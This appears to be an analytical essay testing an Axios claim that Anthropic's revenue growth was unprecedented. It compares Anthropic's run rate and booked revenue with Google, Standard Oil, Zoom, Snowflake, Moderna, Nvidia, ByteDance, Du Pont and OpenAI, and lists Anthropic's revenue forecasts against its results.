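Most of Anthropic's business customers are surely ordinary companies, but the number of customers doesn't show where most of the money comes from. For the Fortune 500 companies among its larger customers, Claude made up less than 0.1% of expenses in the third quarter. All 500 companies together take in roughly $20 trillion a year, or $5 trillion a quarter. Even if all of them had been customers, 0.1% of that would be about $5 billion, less than a third of Anthropic's revenue for the quarter. The $5 billion would include whatever Amazon, Google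 and Microsoft bought for themselves.

At least 70% of the revenue therefore came from outside the largest US companies. Foreign corporations, smaller businesses and individual subscribers must account for much of it, and most of them pay with money they have earned. The 70% also includes start-ups, whose spending is the part of Anthropic's revenue most exposed to a fall in AI investment. Such a fall would reduce their spending and Anthropic's ability to raise money at the same time.

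## The Axios comparison with Standard Oil, Google, Zoom and Snowflake

VandeHei said in Axios on April 13, 2026, that he couldn't find any company, including in technology, oil or wartime manufacturing, that had "scaled organic revenue this quickly at this level as Anthropic".

He didn't call Anthropic the fastest-growing company in American business history. The words "American business history" appear only once in the article, in a sentence about Standard Oil. The broader claim would be false, because tiny companies can grow faster. A start-up whose monthly software sales rise from $10,000 to $1 million in a year has grown 100-fold, which Anthropic never did in a year.

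Others had made similar claims. Dario Amodei called Anthropic the "fastest growing software company in history at the scale that it's at" in the summer of 2025, when its run rate was nearly $4.5 billion, according to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei*. The writer Derek Thompson credited "several analysts" with the view that no company on record had grown so fast at such a scale. The Atlantic, as quoted by Claw Times, called Anthropic "possibly the fastest-growing business in the history of capitalism", without mentioning scale.

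VandeHei also excluded growth from acquisitions and government contracts, which he said had built many of America's biggest companies. "Organic" growth normally excludes only acquisitions, because sales to a government are still a company's own sales. His choice to exclude government contracts as well affects companies such as Moderna, which sold most of its Covid vaccine to governments.

The article doesn't explain how he searched or which companies he ruled out. It names OpenAI, Zoom, Snowflake and Google as the only companies to come close, and discusses Standard Oil separately. OpenAI's run rate came close, at about $25 billion, but grew by only about a fifth in the quarter when Anthropic's more than tripled.

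### Google from 2002 to 2005

Google is the most useful of these comparisons because it grew mainly through its own sales and published its accounts. In early 2002 it switched its main advertising program to charging only when someone clicked on an ad, and in the same quarter it began placing search ads on other companies' websites. Its advertisers could generally leave at any time, much like Anthropic's API customers. Google gives these revenues in its annual report for 2005:

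| Year | Revenue | Growth factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $86 million | – | – |
| 2002 | $440 million | 5.1 | 156 days |
| 2003 | $1,466 million | 3.3 | 210 days |
| 2004 | $3,189 million | 2.2 | 325 days |
| 2005 | $6,139 million | 1.9 | 386 days |

VandeHei's figures for Google's revenue, about $400 million in 2002 and $6 billion in 2005, are therefore right. He then wrote that Anthropic grew by nearly four times as much in one quarter as Google did in those three years. Anthropic's run rate rose by $21 billion and Google's annual revenue by $5.7 billion, a ratio of 3.7.

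But this compares Anthropic's run rate with Google's annual revenue. Google reported revenue of $1.919 billion for the last quarter of 2005, or $7.7 billion annualized. Its run rate at the end of 2002 was probably around $0.8 billion, if revenue grew steadily between 2002 and 2003. Google's run rate therefore rose by about $6.9 billion, a third of Anthropic's $21 billion increase.

The comparison is much less favorable to Anthropic when it uses booked revenue. Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months rose from $4.6 billion at the end of December 2025 to $8.9 billion at the end of March 2026. This $4.4 billion gain was about three-quarters of what Google added in three years. Anthropic overtook Google on this measure in the next quarter, when its twelve-month revenue rose by $10.8 billion.

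Adjusting for inflation narrows the gap further. US consumer prices have risen roughly 80% since 2002 and about two-thirds since 2005, so Google's $440 million in 2002 would be about $0.8 billion in 2026 prices, and its $6.1 billion in 2005 would be about $10.3 billion.

| What the comparison measures | Anthropic's gain in one quarter | Google's gain in three years | Ratio | Ratio in 2026 prices |
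|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run rate against annual revenue (Axios) | $21.0 billion | $5.7 billion | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| Run rate against run rate | $21.0 billion | $6.9 billion | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Twelve-month revenue, January–March 2026 | $4.4 billion | $5.7 billion | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Twelve-month revenue, April–June 2026 | $10.8 billion | $5.7 billion | 1.9 | 1.1 |

Comparing run rates is probably fairest, because a twelve-month total is slow to reflect a jump in the last few weeks. In constant prices, "nearly four times" should therefore be "nearly twice", though that still compares one quarter with three years.

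Dollar gains also depend on how much revenue each company started with, so it helps to compare growth factors. Google's revenue grew by a factor of 14 between 2002 and 2005, doubling about every nine and a half months. Anthropic's run rate was doubling every 55 days in early 2026. It grew by a factor of 3.3 in 96 days, while Google's revenue took a year, from 2002 to 2003, to grow that much.

Anthropic grew faster than Google did at a similar size. Its revenue was $386 million in 2024, slightly less than Google's in 2002, and grew by a factor of 11.9 the following year. Google took more than two years to grow that much.

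To match VandeHei's phrase "at this level", the comparison should use a later period of Google's history, when it was as big as Anthropic was at the start of 2026. In 2026 prices, Google's revenue was about $10 billion in 2005 and $33 billion in 2008 ($21.8 billion before adjusting for inflation). Google therefore took three years to grow roughly as much as Anthropic did in three months, and some of Google's growth came from acquisitions such as YouTube and DoubleClick.

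Google's revenue, like Anthropic's, is gross. It includes the money Google passed on to the websites that carried the ads, which came to $2.1 billion in 2005, or 34% of revenue. Cloud companies probably keep about 8% of Anthropic's revenue. Subtracting these shares from both companies' revenue would raise the Axios ratio from 3.7 to more than 5.

Google was far ahead on profit. It made an operating profit in each of the five years, and its 2005 profit of $2.0 billion was a third of its revenue. In the same annual report, Google warned that its growth rate had generally declined and would keep declining as revenue grew.

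### Standard Oil

John D. Rockefeller and his partners set up Standard Oil in Ohio in 1870 to refine crude oil, mostly into kerosene for lamps. VandeHei gives no revenue for the company. He writes that Rockefeller took 34 years, until 1904, to gain near-monopolistic control of the industry.

Standard Oil took about eight years to become a near-monopoly, not 34. It had roughly 10% of the US oil trade in 1870, according to Vernon's *The Standard Oil Story*, and some 90% by 1878, according to American Heritage. *The American Petroleum Industry* (Williamson, Andreano and Menezes, 1966) also dates the peak of its control to 1878. Its share of refining capacity had fallen to 82% by 1899 and 70% by 1906, as new oil fields opened in places it didn't control.

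Williamson and colleagues don't give Standard Oil's revenue either, but their figures for the whole industry allow an estimate. American refineries produced about 3.3 million barrels of oil products in 1869 and 12.7 million a year around 1879. If Standard Oil had 10% of the first amount and 90% of the second, its output grew from about 0.33 million barrels to 11.4 million:

**growth in output = growth of the industry × growth in market share = 3.9 × 9 ≈ 35**

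Revenue grew less because kerosene got cheaper. The average wholesale price in New York fell from 18.1 cents a gallon in the early 1870s to 8.1 cents in the early 1880s. If prices halved over the decade, Standard Oil's revenue grew by a factor of about 17 and doubled every two and a half years.

Court records give a similar picture. In *United States v. Stand. Oil Co. of New Jersey*, Judge Sanborn (1909) found that the company started with $1 million of capital in 1870 and that its owners' trust held property worth more than $55 million by 1882. Property isn't revenue, and Vernon notes that the original business was worth significantly more than $1 million. At face value, though, the figures imply a doubling time of about two years.

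Much of this growth came from buying competitors. Sanborn counted more than 40 competing refineries that Rockefeller's group acquired between 1870 and 1879. If Standard Oil had kept its 10% share, its output would have grown by a factor of 3.9 in a decade, doubling every five years. Its organic growth was by a factor between 3.9 and 35, since it may have won some of its extra market share by charging less.

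The railroads helped it do both. In 1872 the Pennsylvania Railroad signed a contract with the South Improvement Company, whose main shareholders were Rockefeller and his associates. The railroad was to raise its oil freight rates, refund the company 35–50% of the rate on the company's own shipments, and pay it similar sums on its competitors' shipments. A refiner outside the arrangement would have paid the full rate and helped finance its rival.

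The plan angered Pennsylvanians so much that the legislature repealed the company's charter, and the contract had little or no effect. In *Oral Argument of Frank B. Kellogg, on Behalf of the United States*, the government's lawyer told the Supreme Court that the railroads continued the rebates by other means. He cited a letter in which the manager of an allied pipeline asked for 20 cents on every barrel of crude oil the railroad carried. According to Kellogg, Rockefeller admitted buying 17 of about 20 refineries in Cleveland, and the company promptly dismantled 12 refineries.

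Kellogg was arguing one side of the case. Sanborn's court ruled against Standard Oil because it had combined competing companies, and found it unnecessary to decide whether the rebate charges were true. Standard Oil's acquisitions are enough to show that its growth was not purely organic.

Standard Oil grew slowly once it dominated the market. A table in the federal Industrial Commission's report of 1900, *Business of Standard Oil Company and Other Refiners*, shows that the company's US sales rose 10%, from 18.1 million barrels in 1894 to 20.0 million in 1898. The value of the whole American oil industry's output, including transport and retail sales, rose from $106 million in 1879 to $373 million in 1904, doubling about every 14 years.

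Price indexes for that period are rough, but a dollar in 1879 or 1904 bought about as much as $35 does now. The entire industry's $373 million would be about $13 billion today, less than the $21 billion Anthropic added to its run rate in 96 days.

That comparison is a little unfair to Standard Oil because the American economy was so much smaller then. The company's sales in 1879, at refinery prices, were probably about $54 million, or 0.6% of the country's net national product. Anthropic's $30 billion was about 0.1% of the US economy in 2026. But even on this measure, the most favorable to Standard Oil, Anthropic grew faster. Its share of the economy rose by about 0.07 percentage points in one quarter, while Standard Oil's rose by an average of about 0.06 points a year during the 1870s.

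Standard Oil was far more profitable for its size. In 1907, a company accountant told a federal court that its profits for 1899–1906 totaled $490 million, the Press Association reported. That is about $61 million a year, or $2.1 billion in today's money. A later newspaper item, *Oil—and Dollars*, put the average annual profit since 1906 at close to $80 million.

### Zoom

VandeHei writes that Zoom, the video meeting company, roughly quadrupled its revenue during the pandemic. This is correct for the fiscal year that ended in January 2021.

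| Fiscal year ending in January | Revenue | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.62 billion | 88% |
| 2021 | $2.65 billion | 326% |
| 2022 | $4.10 billion | 55% |
| 2023 | $4.39 billion | 7% |
| 2024 | $4.53 billion | 3% |
| 2025 | $4.67 billion | 3% |

Zoom grew faster at its peak than the annual figures suggest. Its quarterly revenue rose by a factor of 3.5 in two quarters, from $188 million in the three months to January 2020 to $664 million in the three months to July. Anthropic's booked revenue grew by a factor of 5.7 in the two quarters to June 2026.

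Most of Zoom's jump came between March and May 2020, when offices and schools closed. Zoom didn't publish monthly revenue, but its run rate may well have tripled in those three months, which would be close to Anthropic's growth in early 2026. VandeHei's statement that Anthropic was "crushing that rate" may therefore be wrong for Zoom's best three months. He was right about Anthropic's larger base, since Zoom started from a run rate of less than $1 billion and Anthropic from $9 billion.

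Zoom's growth stopped because the pandemic had brought forward years of demand. By 2021 most organizations that needed video conferencing had bought it. Zoom mainly charges a fixed price for each person who hosts meetings, so a company with enough licenses had little reason to spend more, however many meetings it held. Then offices and schools reopened, and some individuals and small businesses canceled their subscriptions. Microsoft also included its rival, Teams, in office software that many companies already paid for.

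Zoom's revenue did not collapse, however. It kept nearly all the sales it had gained and stopped adding new ones.

Unlike Zoom, Anthropic gets most of its revenue from usage fees, so an existing customer can spend nine times as much without hiring anyone. It can also cut its spending within days, while a company with an annual Zoom contract has to wait for it to expire. Anthropic's revenue could keep growing for longer than Zoom's did, but it could also fall faster.

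### Snowflake

Snowflake stores and analyzes companies' data in the cloud. Like Anthropic, it charges customers mainly for how much they use, so its pricing is closer to Anthropic's than Zoom's is.

VandeHei writes that Snowflake took a decade to reach $1 billion, even though its revenue was more than doubling each year when it went public in 2020. That is about right. The company started in 2012, and its annual revenue first passed $1 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2022, when it rose from $592 million to $1.22 billion. Revenue reached $3.63 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025.

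According to VandeHei, Anthropic reached $1 billion in three years. Its revenue run rate reached $1 billion at the end of 2024, between three and four years after its founding, and its booked revenue for a twelve-month period passed $1 billion by mid-2025. Even measured by booked revenue, Anthropic took less than half as long as Snowflake to reach $1 billion.

Counting from the founding is somewhat arbitrary, because both companies spent their first years building a product. Snowflake reached $1 billion of annual revenue about seven years after launching its product in late 2014, while Anthropic got there a little over two years after launching Claude in March 2023.

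How long a company took to reach $1 billion also doesn't show how fast it would grow at Anthropic's later size. Snowflake has never reached the $9 billion run rate from which Anthropic started 2026, so we can't use it to check the part of the claim about growth "at this level".

Salesforce, a larger software company, is a more relevant comparison. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it hit a $30 billion revenue run rate* points out that Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, took about 20 years to reach $30 billion in annual revenue. It says Anthropic did it in under three years "from a standing start", but Anthropic's figure is again a run rate, not annual revenue. Anthropic's revenue over twelve months passed $30 billion around September 2026, about three and a half years after it launched Claude, which is still far less time than Salesforce took.

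### The companies side by side

For each company, the table uses the period that best shows its rapid growth, usually the one VandeHei chose. Anthropic appears twice because its run rate shouldn't be compared directly with other companies' annual revenue.

| Company | Base | Period | Growth factor | Dollars added | Added in 2026 prices | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, run rate | $9 billion | 96 days to April 6, 2026 | 3.3 | $21 billion | $21 billion | 55 days |
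| Anthropic, booked revenue | $386 million | 2024 to 2025 | 11.9 | $4.2 billion | about $4.3 billion | 102 days |
| Google | $440 million | 2002 to 2005 | 14.0 | $5.7 billion | $9.5 billion | 288 days |
| Zoom | $623 million | Fiscal 2020 to 2021 | 4.3 | $2.0 billion | $2.5 billion | 175 days |
| Snowflake | $592 million | Fiscal 2021 to 2022 | 2.1 | $0.6 billion | $0.7 billion | 350 days |
| Standard Oil (estimate) | about $3 million | 1870 to 1879 | about 17 | about $50 million | about $1.8 billion | about 2.5 years |

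VandeHei's main claim holds for all four companies. None of them grew as fast as Anthropic from a comparable base, whether measured by run rate or booked revenue, and adjusting for inflation doesn't change the order. Google is the only one whose growth from about $10 billion to $30 billion in today's money is well documented, and it took roughly eleven times as long as Anthropic.

Some of his supporting details are weaker. His claim that Anthropic covered "nearly four times" Google's ground mixes two kinds of revenue and ignores 20 years of inflation. Standard Oil dominated its industry within a decade, and Zoom may have matched Anthropic's percentage growth for a few months.

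The comparison also does little to test the claim about "any industry" and "any era." Zoom and Snowflake were less than a tenth of Anthropic's size when they grew fastest, so they are poor comparisons for growth from $9 billion. A serious challenger would need to have multiplied billions of dollars in sales within months.

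## Other candidates for the fastest growth: Moderna, Nvidia, Meta, Tesla and ByteDance

"Fastest" can mean at least four things: the largest multiple of revenue from a similar starting size, the most dollars added in a year, the shortest time from one level of revenue to another, or the longest time growing at a given pace.

Which company grew fastest depends on the measure. The vaccine makers BioNTech and Moderna, starting from several hundred million dollars, multiplied their revenue more in one year than Anthropic did. The chipmaker Nvidia added more revenue in a year than Anthropic. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, grew its revenue from $10 billion to $100 billion in about four years, and Tesla's revenue grew about 70% a year for a decade. Anthropic leads when growth is measured from a base of several billion dollars, or when the measure is growth of roughly tenfold a year.

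### Moderna and BioNTech

Moderna is the strongest counterexample to the Axios claim. It had never sold a product before its Covid vaccine. Its revenue rose 23-fold, from $803 million in 2020 to $18.5 billion in 2021, according to company results reported by the Austrian finance site finanzen.at (2022). Anthropic's revenue grew 11.9-fold between 2024 and 2025, from a base half as large.

Most of Moderna's 2020 revenue was grant money, mainly from the US government, and only about $200 million came from selling its vaccine. Product sales grew 88-fold the following year.

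Quarterly figures give a closer comparison, because Anthropic and Moderna each had a quarter with a little under $200 million of revenue shortly before their growth sped up. Anthropic's was the last quarter of 2024, when its revenue was $197 million according to Cape Fear Advisors, and Moderna's was the third quarter of 2020.

| Quarters after the start | Moderna | Multiple of its start | Anthropic | Multiple of its start |
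|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $157 million | 1 | $197 million | 1 |
| 1 | $571 million | 4 | $376 million | 2 |
| 2 | $1,937 million | 12 | $787 million | 4 |
| 3 | $4,354 million | 28 | $1,382 million | 7 |
| 4 | $4,969 million | 32 | $2,040 million | 10 |
| 5 | $7,211 million | 46 | $4,731 million | 24 |
| 6 | $6,066 million | 39 | $11,555 million | 59 |
| 7 | $4,749 million | 30 | $16,956 million | 86 |

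Moderna was far ahead of Anthropic for five quarters. Then Moderna's sales began to fall while Anthropic's more than doubled, and by the seventh quarter Anthropic had grown almost three times as much as Moderna.

From a larger starting base, however, Anthropic grew faster than Moderna. Moderna's revenue was $2.73 billion in the twelve months to March 2021, and Anthropic's was $2.74 billion in the twelve months to September 2025. Over the following year, Moderna's revenue grew by a factor of 8.3 and Anthropic's by a factor of 12.9.

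VandeHei's claim was about growth from a run rate of about $9 billion. Moderna's annualized revenue (quarterly revenue times four) rose from $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2021 to $28.8 billion in the last quarter, or from roughly $9 billion to about $34 billion in 2026 prices. Moderna therefore made nearly the same climb as Anthropic in three quarters. Anthropic, measured the same way, went from $8.2 billion to $46.2 billion in two quarters. Moderna came much closer to Anthropic's pace than Google, which took about three years.

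Moderna's growth stopped almost immediately after that climb. BioSpace's *Moderna Projects COVID-19 Vaccine Sales at $19 Billion for 2022* reported a forecast barely above the previous year's revenue, and actual revenue in 2022 was about $19.3 billion. Revenue then fell to $6.8 billion in 2023 and $3.2 billion in 2024, 83% below the peak. Most people who wanted a vaccine had received one, fewer came back for boosters, and governments had doses left over.

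People usually reply that Moderna shouldn't count because governments bought its vaccine in an emergency. VandeHei excluded growth from government contracts for a similar reason, writing of Anthropic that "this is customers lining up to buy".

The US government ordered 100 million doses of Moderna's vaccine in August 2020, four months before regulators authorized it. Moderna's growth in 2021 mostly depended on how quickly it could fill orders like that one, so it is weak evidence of how quickly millions of separate buyers might adopt a new product. According to the trade publication Pharmaceutical Technology, the company sold 807 million doses that year for $17.7 billion, or about $22 each. A small number of health ministries were responsible for most of those purchases and could also stop ordering.

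But Moderna still grew this fast, even though an emergency was the reason. Governments could also choose between several vaccines, some of them much cheaper, and they paid Moderna's price because its vaccine worked well, so these were organic sales in the normal sense. Someone who wants to know whether any company has ever grown 12-fold in a year from Anthropic's 2024 size should count Moderna, which did. Excluding it makes more sense for someone who wants to know whether Anthropic's revenue is likely to last.

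BioNTech, the German company that developed a similar vaccine with Pfizer, grew even faster. Its revenue rose from €482 million in 2020 to €19.0 billion in 2021, a factor of 39. Most of the 2021 revenue was its share of Pfizer's profit on the vaccine, which is a net figure, so gross accounting would have made the total larger. BioNTech's revenue also fell afterwards, to about €2.8 billion in 2024.

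### Dollars added in a year

The table shows some of the largest one-year gains among the companies in this comparison, in the prices of the time.

| Company | Years compared | Revenue before | Revenue after | Growth factor | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderna | 2020 and 2021 | $0.8 billion | $18.5 billion | 23 | $18 billion |
| BioNTech | 2020 and 2021 | €0.5 billion | €19.0 billion | 39 | about $22 billion |
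| Tesla | 2021 and 2022 | $53.8 billion | $81.5 billion | 1.5 | $28 billion |
| Meta | 2020 and 2021 | $86.0 billion | $117.9 billion | 1.4 | $32 billion |
| Anthropic | Years to September 2025 and 2026 | $2.7 billion | $35.3 billion | 12.9 | $33 billion |
| Pfizer | 2020 and 2021 | $41.9 billion | $81.3 billion | 1.9 | $39 billion |
| Nvidia | Fiscal years to January 2025 and 2026 | $130.5 billion | $215.9 billion | 1.7 | $85 billion |

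Anthropic added about as much revenue as Meta did in its best year up to 2021, although Meta started that year with more than 30 times as much. Pfizer added more than either in 2021, and its Covid vaccine alone added more than all of Anthropic's products together. Statista (2022) attributes $36.8 billion of Pfizer's 2021 revenue to the vaccine, up from about $150 million the year before.

Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI companies use, so its growth comes from the same boom as Anthropic's. Its $85 billion gain is more than two and a half times Anthropic's. The gap is smaller if we compare annualized revenue. Anthropic's run rate rose by $72 billion in the first ten months of 2026, while Nvidia's quarterly revenue, multiplied by four, rose by about $115 billion in the year to January 2026.

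Amazon and ExxonMobil have each added more revenue in a single year than Nvidia. Amazon added about $106 billion in 2020, when the pandemic pushed shoppers online, and ExxonMobil added $128 billion in 2022, mainly because oil and gas prices jumped. A company with hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue can add this much while growing less than 50%, so dollars added is a poor measure of speed on its own.

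### From $10 billion to $100 billion

In October 2025 Epoch AI compared OpenAI's revenue forecast with the growth of earlier companies. OpenAI reportedly expected its revenue to grow from $13 billion in 2025 to $100 billion by 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI searched the past fifty years for US companies whose annual sales had grown from $10 billion to $100 billion within ten years.

It found seven, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI needs new scaling laws*. Tesla and Meta were the fastest, at seven years each, and Google took a decade. Many other companies grew quickly to $10 billion and then stalled. Moderna and Cheniere Energy, which exports natural gas, have never passed $40 billion.

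Meta's seven years match its reported revenue, which was $12.5 billion in 2014 and $117.9 billion in 2021. Tesla has never reported $100 billion in a calendar year. Its highest total was $97.7 billion, in 2024. Epoch AI probably either adjusted for inflation, which brings Tesla's $96.8 billion for 2023 to about $102 billion in 2025 prices, or accepted a total slightly below $100 billion.

Nvidia's rank depends on the inflation adjustment. Without it, Nvidia's revenue first passed $10 billion in the fiscal year to January 2019 and $100 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025. That is six years, which would beat both record holders. Adjusting for inflation moves the start back by a year, which ties Nvidia with them.

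ByteDance was faster than all of them. It is a private company, so its figures come from press reports and may be inexact. Its reported revenue was about $7 billion in 2018, $17 billion in 2019, $34 billion in 2020 and well over $100 billion in 2023. It took about four years to go from its first year above $10 billion to its first above $100 billion. Epoch AI's study didn't include ByteDance because it covered only US companies.

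FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025) uses a longer stretch, from $1 billion to $100 billion, and ByteDance leads there too:

| Company | Period | Years from $1 billion to $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1990–2018 | 28 |
| Amazon | 1997–2015 | 18 |
| Google | 2003–2017 | 14 |
| Facebook (now Meta) | 2009–2021 | 11 |
| ByteDance | 2017–2023 | 6 |

Two of these rows contain small errors, though correcting them doesn't change the order. Amazon's revenue first passed $1 billion in 1999, so it took 16 years. Facebook's passed $1 billion in 2010, which matches the 11 years in the table but not the dates beside it.

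Anthropic can't hold either record yet, because it hasn't reached $100 billion on any measure. Its run rate passed $1 billion around the end of 2024 and $10 billion in January 2026, and was $81 billion at the end of October. If it kept growing as fast as it has since July, it would reach $100 billion around the end of January 2027, roughly a year after passing $10 billion.

The other companies' times are based on annual revenue, though, and by that measure Anthropic is further from $100 billion. Its booked revenue over the previous twelve months passed $10 billion in April 2026 and reached $35.3 billion by the end of September. Its first calendar year with more than $10 billion in booked revenue will be 2026. It has to book $100 billion in a single calendar year by 2032 to beat Tesla and Meta, and by 2029 to beat ByteDance.

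Moderna's twelve-month revenue grew from $1 billion to $10 billion in between seven and eight months of 2021, faster than Anthropic's, which took about a year.

### How long the pace lasted

Anthropic's revenue grew by a factor of 9.4 in 2024 and 11.9 in 2025. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026* (2026) reports, citing the amended prospectus, that revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was still up 1,127% on a year earlier. That makes nearly three years of roughly tenfold annual growth. The growth in 2024 is the least impressive because Anthropic started that year with only $41 million of revenue. Few companies have grown 12-fold in a year from more than $1 billion a quarter, as Anthropic did between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026.

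OpenAI has grown more slowly and very steadily. Epoch AI (2025) fitted two models to OpenAI's reported run rates, one with constant growth and one that allowed the growth rate to change once. The second fitted better, with growth slowing at the end of 2023 from a factor of 13.8 a year to a factor of 3.2 (margin of error 3.0 to 3.4). The run rate rose from $2 billion at that point to $13 billion in August 2025. Over the next year it tripled to more than $40 billion, so OpenAI had kept up about the same pace for more than two and a half years.

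Tesla leads over a longer period if we lower the threshold. Its revenue rose from $413 million in 2012 to $81.5 billion in 2022, an average of about 70% a year. Growth then fell to 19% in 2023 and 1% in 2024.

Nvidia is the best example of fast growth at a very large size. Its revenue more than doubled in each of two consecutive fiscal years, from $27 billion to $61 billion and then to $130.5 billion. Its annualized revenue was $104 billion in the quarter to April 2024, $176 billion a year later, and about $272 billion in the quarter to January 2026. It grew roughly 70% a year over that period, from a level that Anthropic has yet to reach.

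### Du Pont in the First World War

The Axios claim also covers wartime manufacturing, but the article doesn't name a manufacturer. Du Pont, the American gunpowder maker, is a good test because it grew enormously during the First World War and some of its figures survive.

Du Pont's revenue from powder and explosives rose about 13-fold in four years, from $25 million in 1914 to $319 million in 1918, according to Sass (2012), in *World War I Centennial*. Revenue for the five years totaled $1.245 billion. A US Senate committee investigating the arms trade heard the same total in 1934, according to *WAR ORDERS* (1934), in the Evening Star, a New Zealand newspaper. The article gives the company's 1913 business as $36 million, and growth from that figure to the 1918 one would be about 9-fold.

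The total shows that most of the growth came early. If sales had risen by the same percentage every year from $25 million to $319 million, the five years would have added up to about $650 million. The real total was nearly twice that. Subtracting the sales for 1914 and 1918 leaves about $900 million for the three years in between, an average of $300 million a year. Du Pont must have reached $300 million by 1917 at the latest, and quite possibly by 1916. In percentage terms, its best year may not have been far behind Anthropic's 2025.

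Du Pont's sales were much smaller than Anthropic's, however, growing from about $0.8 billion to about $7 billion in 2026 prices. They never reached the $9 billion from which Anthropic started 2026, so Du Pont is not a counterexample to VandeHei's claim about growth at that level. Du Pont was larger relative to the economy, with 1918 sales of about 0.4% of US national product, compared with about 0.25% for Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion.

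Du Pont's customers paid for most of its expansion. The magazine Financial History (2017) describes an order from France in October 1914 for eight million pounds of cannon powder. France agreed to pay more than twice what the US government had been paying. It paid half of the contract up front and another 30% when the powder reached the drying house, so the French government largely financed the new plants. Du Pont's managers insisted on such terms because they remembered the Spanish-American War and expected the orders to end as suddenly as they had begun.

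Around 1940, Time reported that Du Pont had sold $299 million worth of goods in the previous year. Du Pont was by then a large chemicals company selling nylon, paint and cellophane, but its sales were still lower than its 1918 revenue from powder and explosives alone.

One company isn't enough to answer the question for all wartime manufacturers. American aircraft makers in the Second World War are the obvious ones to check next, but they also sold almost entirely to governments, so VandeHei's exclusion would probably remove them anyway.

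### OpenAI and Anthropic combined

Epoch AI researchers You and Bye caution that Anthropic was catching up with and overtaking a larger rival, and that a company in that position can grow much faster than its market. To remove this effect, they add the two companies' run rates together.

| Start of period | Combined run rate | Growth factor per year from then |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | 3.1 |
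| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 4.7 |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 7.5 |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | – |

The 7.5 is an annualized rate. The combined run rate had actually grown by a factor of 3.5 by August.

These totals make it possible to split Anthropic's growth into two parts:

**Anthropic's growth factor = growth factor of the combined run rate × growth factor of Anthropic's share**

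| Period | Anthropic's growth factor | Combined growth factor | Anthropic's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 9.0 | 4.6 | 15% to 30% |
| January–March 2026 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 30% to 55% |
| April–August 2026 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 55% to 62% |

In the first quarter of 2026, growth in Anthropic and OpenAI's combined run rate and Anthropic's larger share of it contributed about equally to Anthropic's growth. If Anthropic had kept its 30% share, it would have had about $16.5 billion of the $55 billion combined run rate at the end of March. The rest of its $30 billion came from the larger share, though OpenAI's run rate also rose that quarter.

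After March, most of Anthropic's growth came from growth in its combined run rate with OpenAI, and its share of that total may since have fallen. Reports of OpenAI's run rate in September differ. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that its annual recurring revenue, a measure similar to run rate, was nearing $70 billion. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, cites a *Financial Times* report of nearly $50 billion and a Bloomberg report that OpenAI expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year. The lower figure fits better with that expectation. It would put the combined run rate at about $121 billion at the end of September and Anthropic's share at 59%. If OpenAI's run rate were $70 billion, Anthropic's share would be only 50%.

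Given this caveat, Anthropic deserves less of the credit for its growth, but the two companies' combined growth is also a record. Together they grew from $30 billion to $105 billion in under eight months. Nvidia took about two years to grow from $27 billion to more than $105 billion. You and Bye note that it is extremely rare for a technology company with more than $1 billion of revenue even to double in a year.

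Combining rivals' sales can make other industries' growth look faster too. Moderna and Pfizer together sold about $0.35 billion of Covid vaccine in 2020 and $54.5 billion in 2021, more than 150 times as much. Their sales then rose only about 3% in 2022. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue hasn't grown that fast in a single year, but its growth has already lasted much longer.

### Companies missing from the comparison

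These comparisons cover only companies that someone thought to check. Most are famous, American and still in business, which biases the list toward companies whose growth lasted. Epoch AI searched more systematically but may also have missed some.

Tesla and Meta each took seven years to go from above $10 billion to above $100 billion in annual revenue, which is a record only if Enron is excluded. Enron, an energy trader, reported revenue of $13.3 billion for 1996 and $100.8 billion for 2000, four years later, and went bankrupt in December 2001. There are good reasons to exclude it. It counted the full value of the energy it traded as revenue, where a broker would have counted only its margin, and its accounts turned out to be fraudulent.

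A company missing from this comparison could only weaken the claim that Anthropic grew fastest, and one that grew faster would disprove it.

Old revenue records are sparse. Standard Oil's revenue has to be estimated from barrels and prices, and Du Pont's war sales became widely known because a Senate committee asked about them 16 years later. Private companies outside the United States often publish no financial results.

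A forgotten company from before 1900 is still unlikely to have grown faster than Anthropic from a similar size. A run rate of $9 billion today equals roughly $230 million in 1900, and hardly any companies were that large then. Those that were, such as the biggest railroads, took decades to reach that size or grew by mergers. If a company did grow faster, it more likely dates from the twentieth century or later, and was perhaps a wartime supplier, a commodity trader or a private company in Asia whose accounts never became public.

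## Forecasts of Anthropic's revenue and the slowdown after spring 2026

Nearly every forecast of Anthropic's revenue published before the summer of 2026 was too low, and Anthropic's own forecasts were among the lowest. Growth slowed that summer, and it is still unclear whether the slowdown was temporary or the start of a longer decline in the growth rate.

### Anthropic's own forecasts

Anthropic forecast 2025 revenue of $2 billion in its base case and $4 billion in its optimistic case, according to The Information. It booked $4.6 billion. The table compares this and later forecasts with the results.

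| Forecast made | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Revenue of $2 billion (base) to $4 billion (optimistic) in 2025 | $4.6 billion |
| February 2025 | Revenue of $12 billion (base) to $34.5 billion (high) in 2027 | $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 |
| Summer 2025 | Revenue of $15.2 billion in 2026, $38.9 billion in 2027 and up to $70 billion in 2028 | Passed the 2026 figure in late June 2026 |
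| October 2025 | Run rate of $20 billion (base) to $26 billion (best case) at the end of 2026 | Over $30 billion by April 6, 2026 |
| December 2025 | Run rate of $28 billion (conservative) to $32 billion at the end of 2026 | Over $30 billion by April 6, 2026 |
| January 2026 | Revenue of up to $18 billion in 2026 and $55 billion in 2027 | Passed the 2026 figure in July 2026 |
| By May 2026 | Revenue of $10.9 billion in the second quarter | $11.6 billion |

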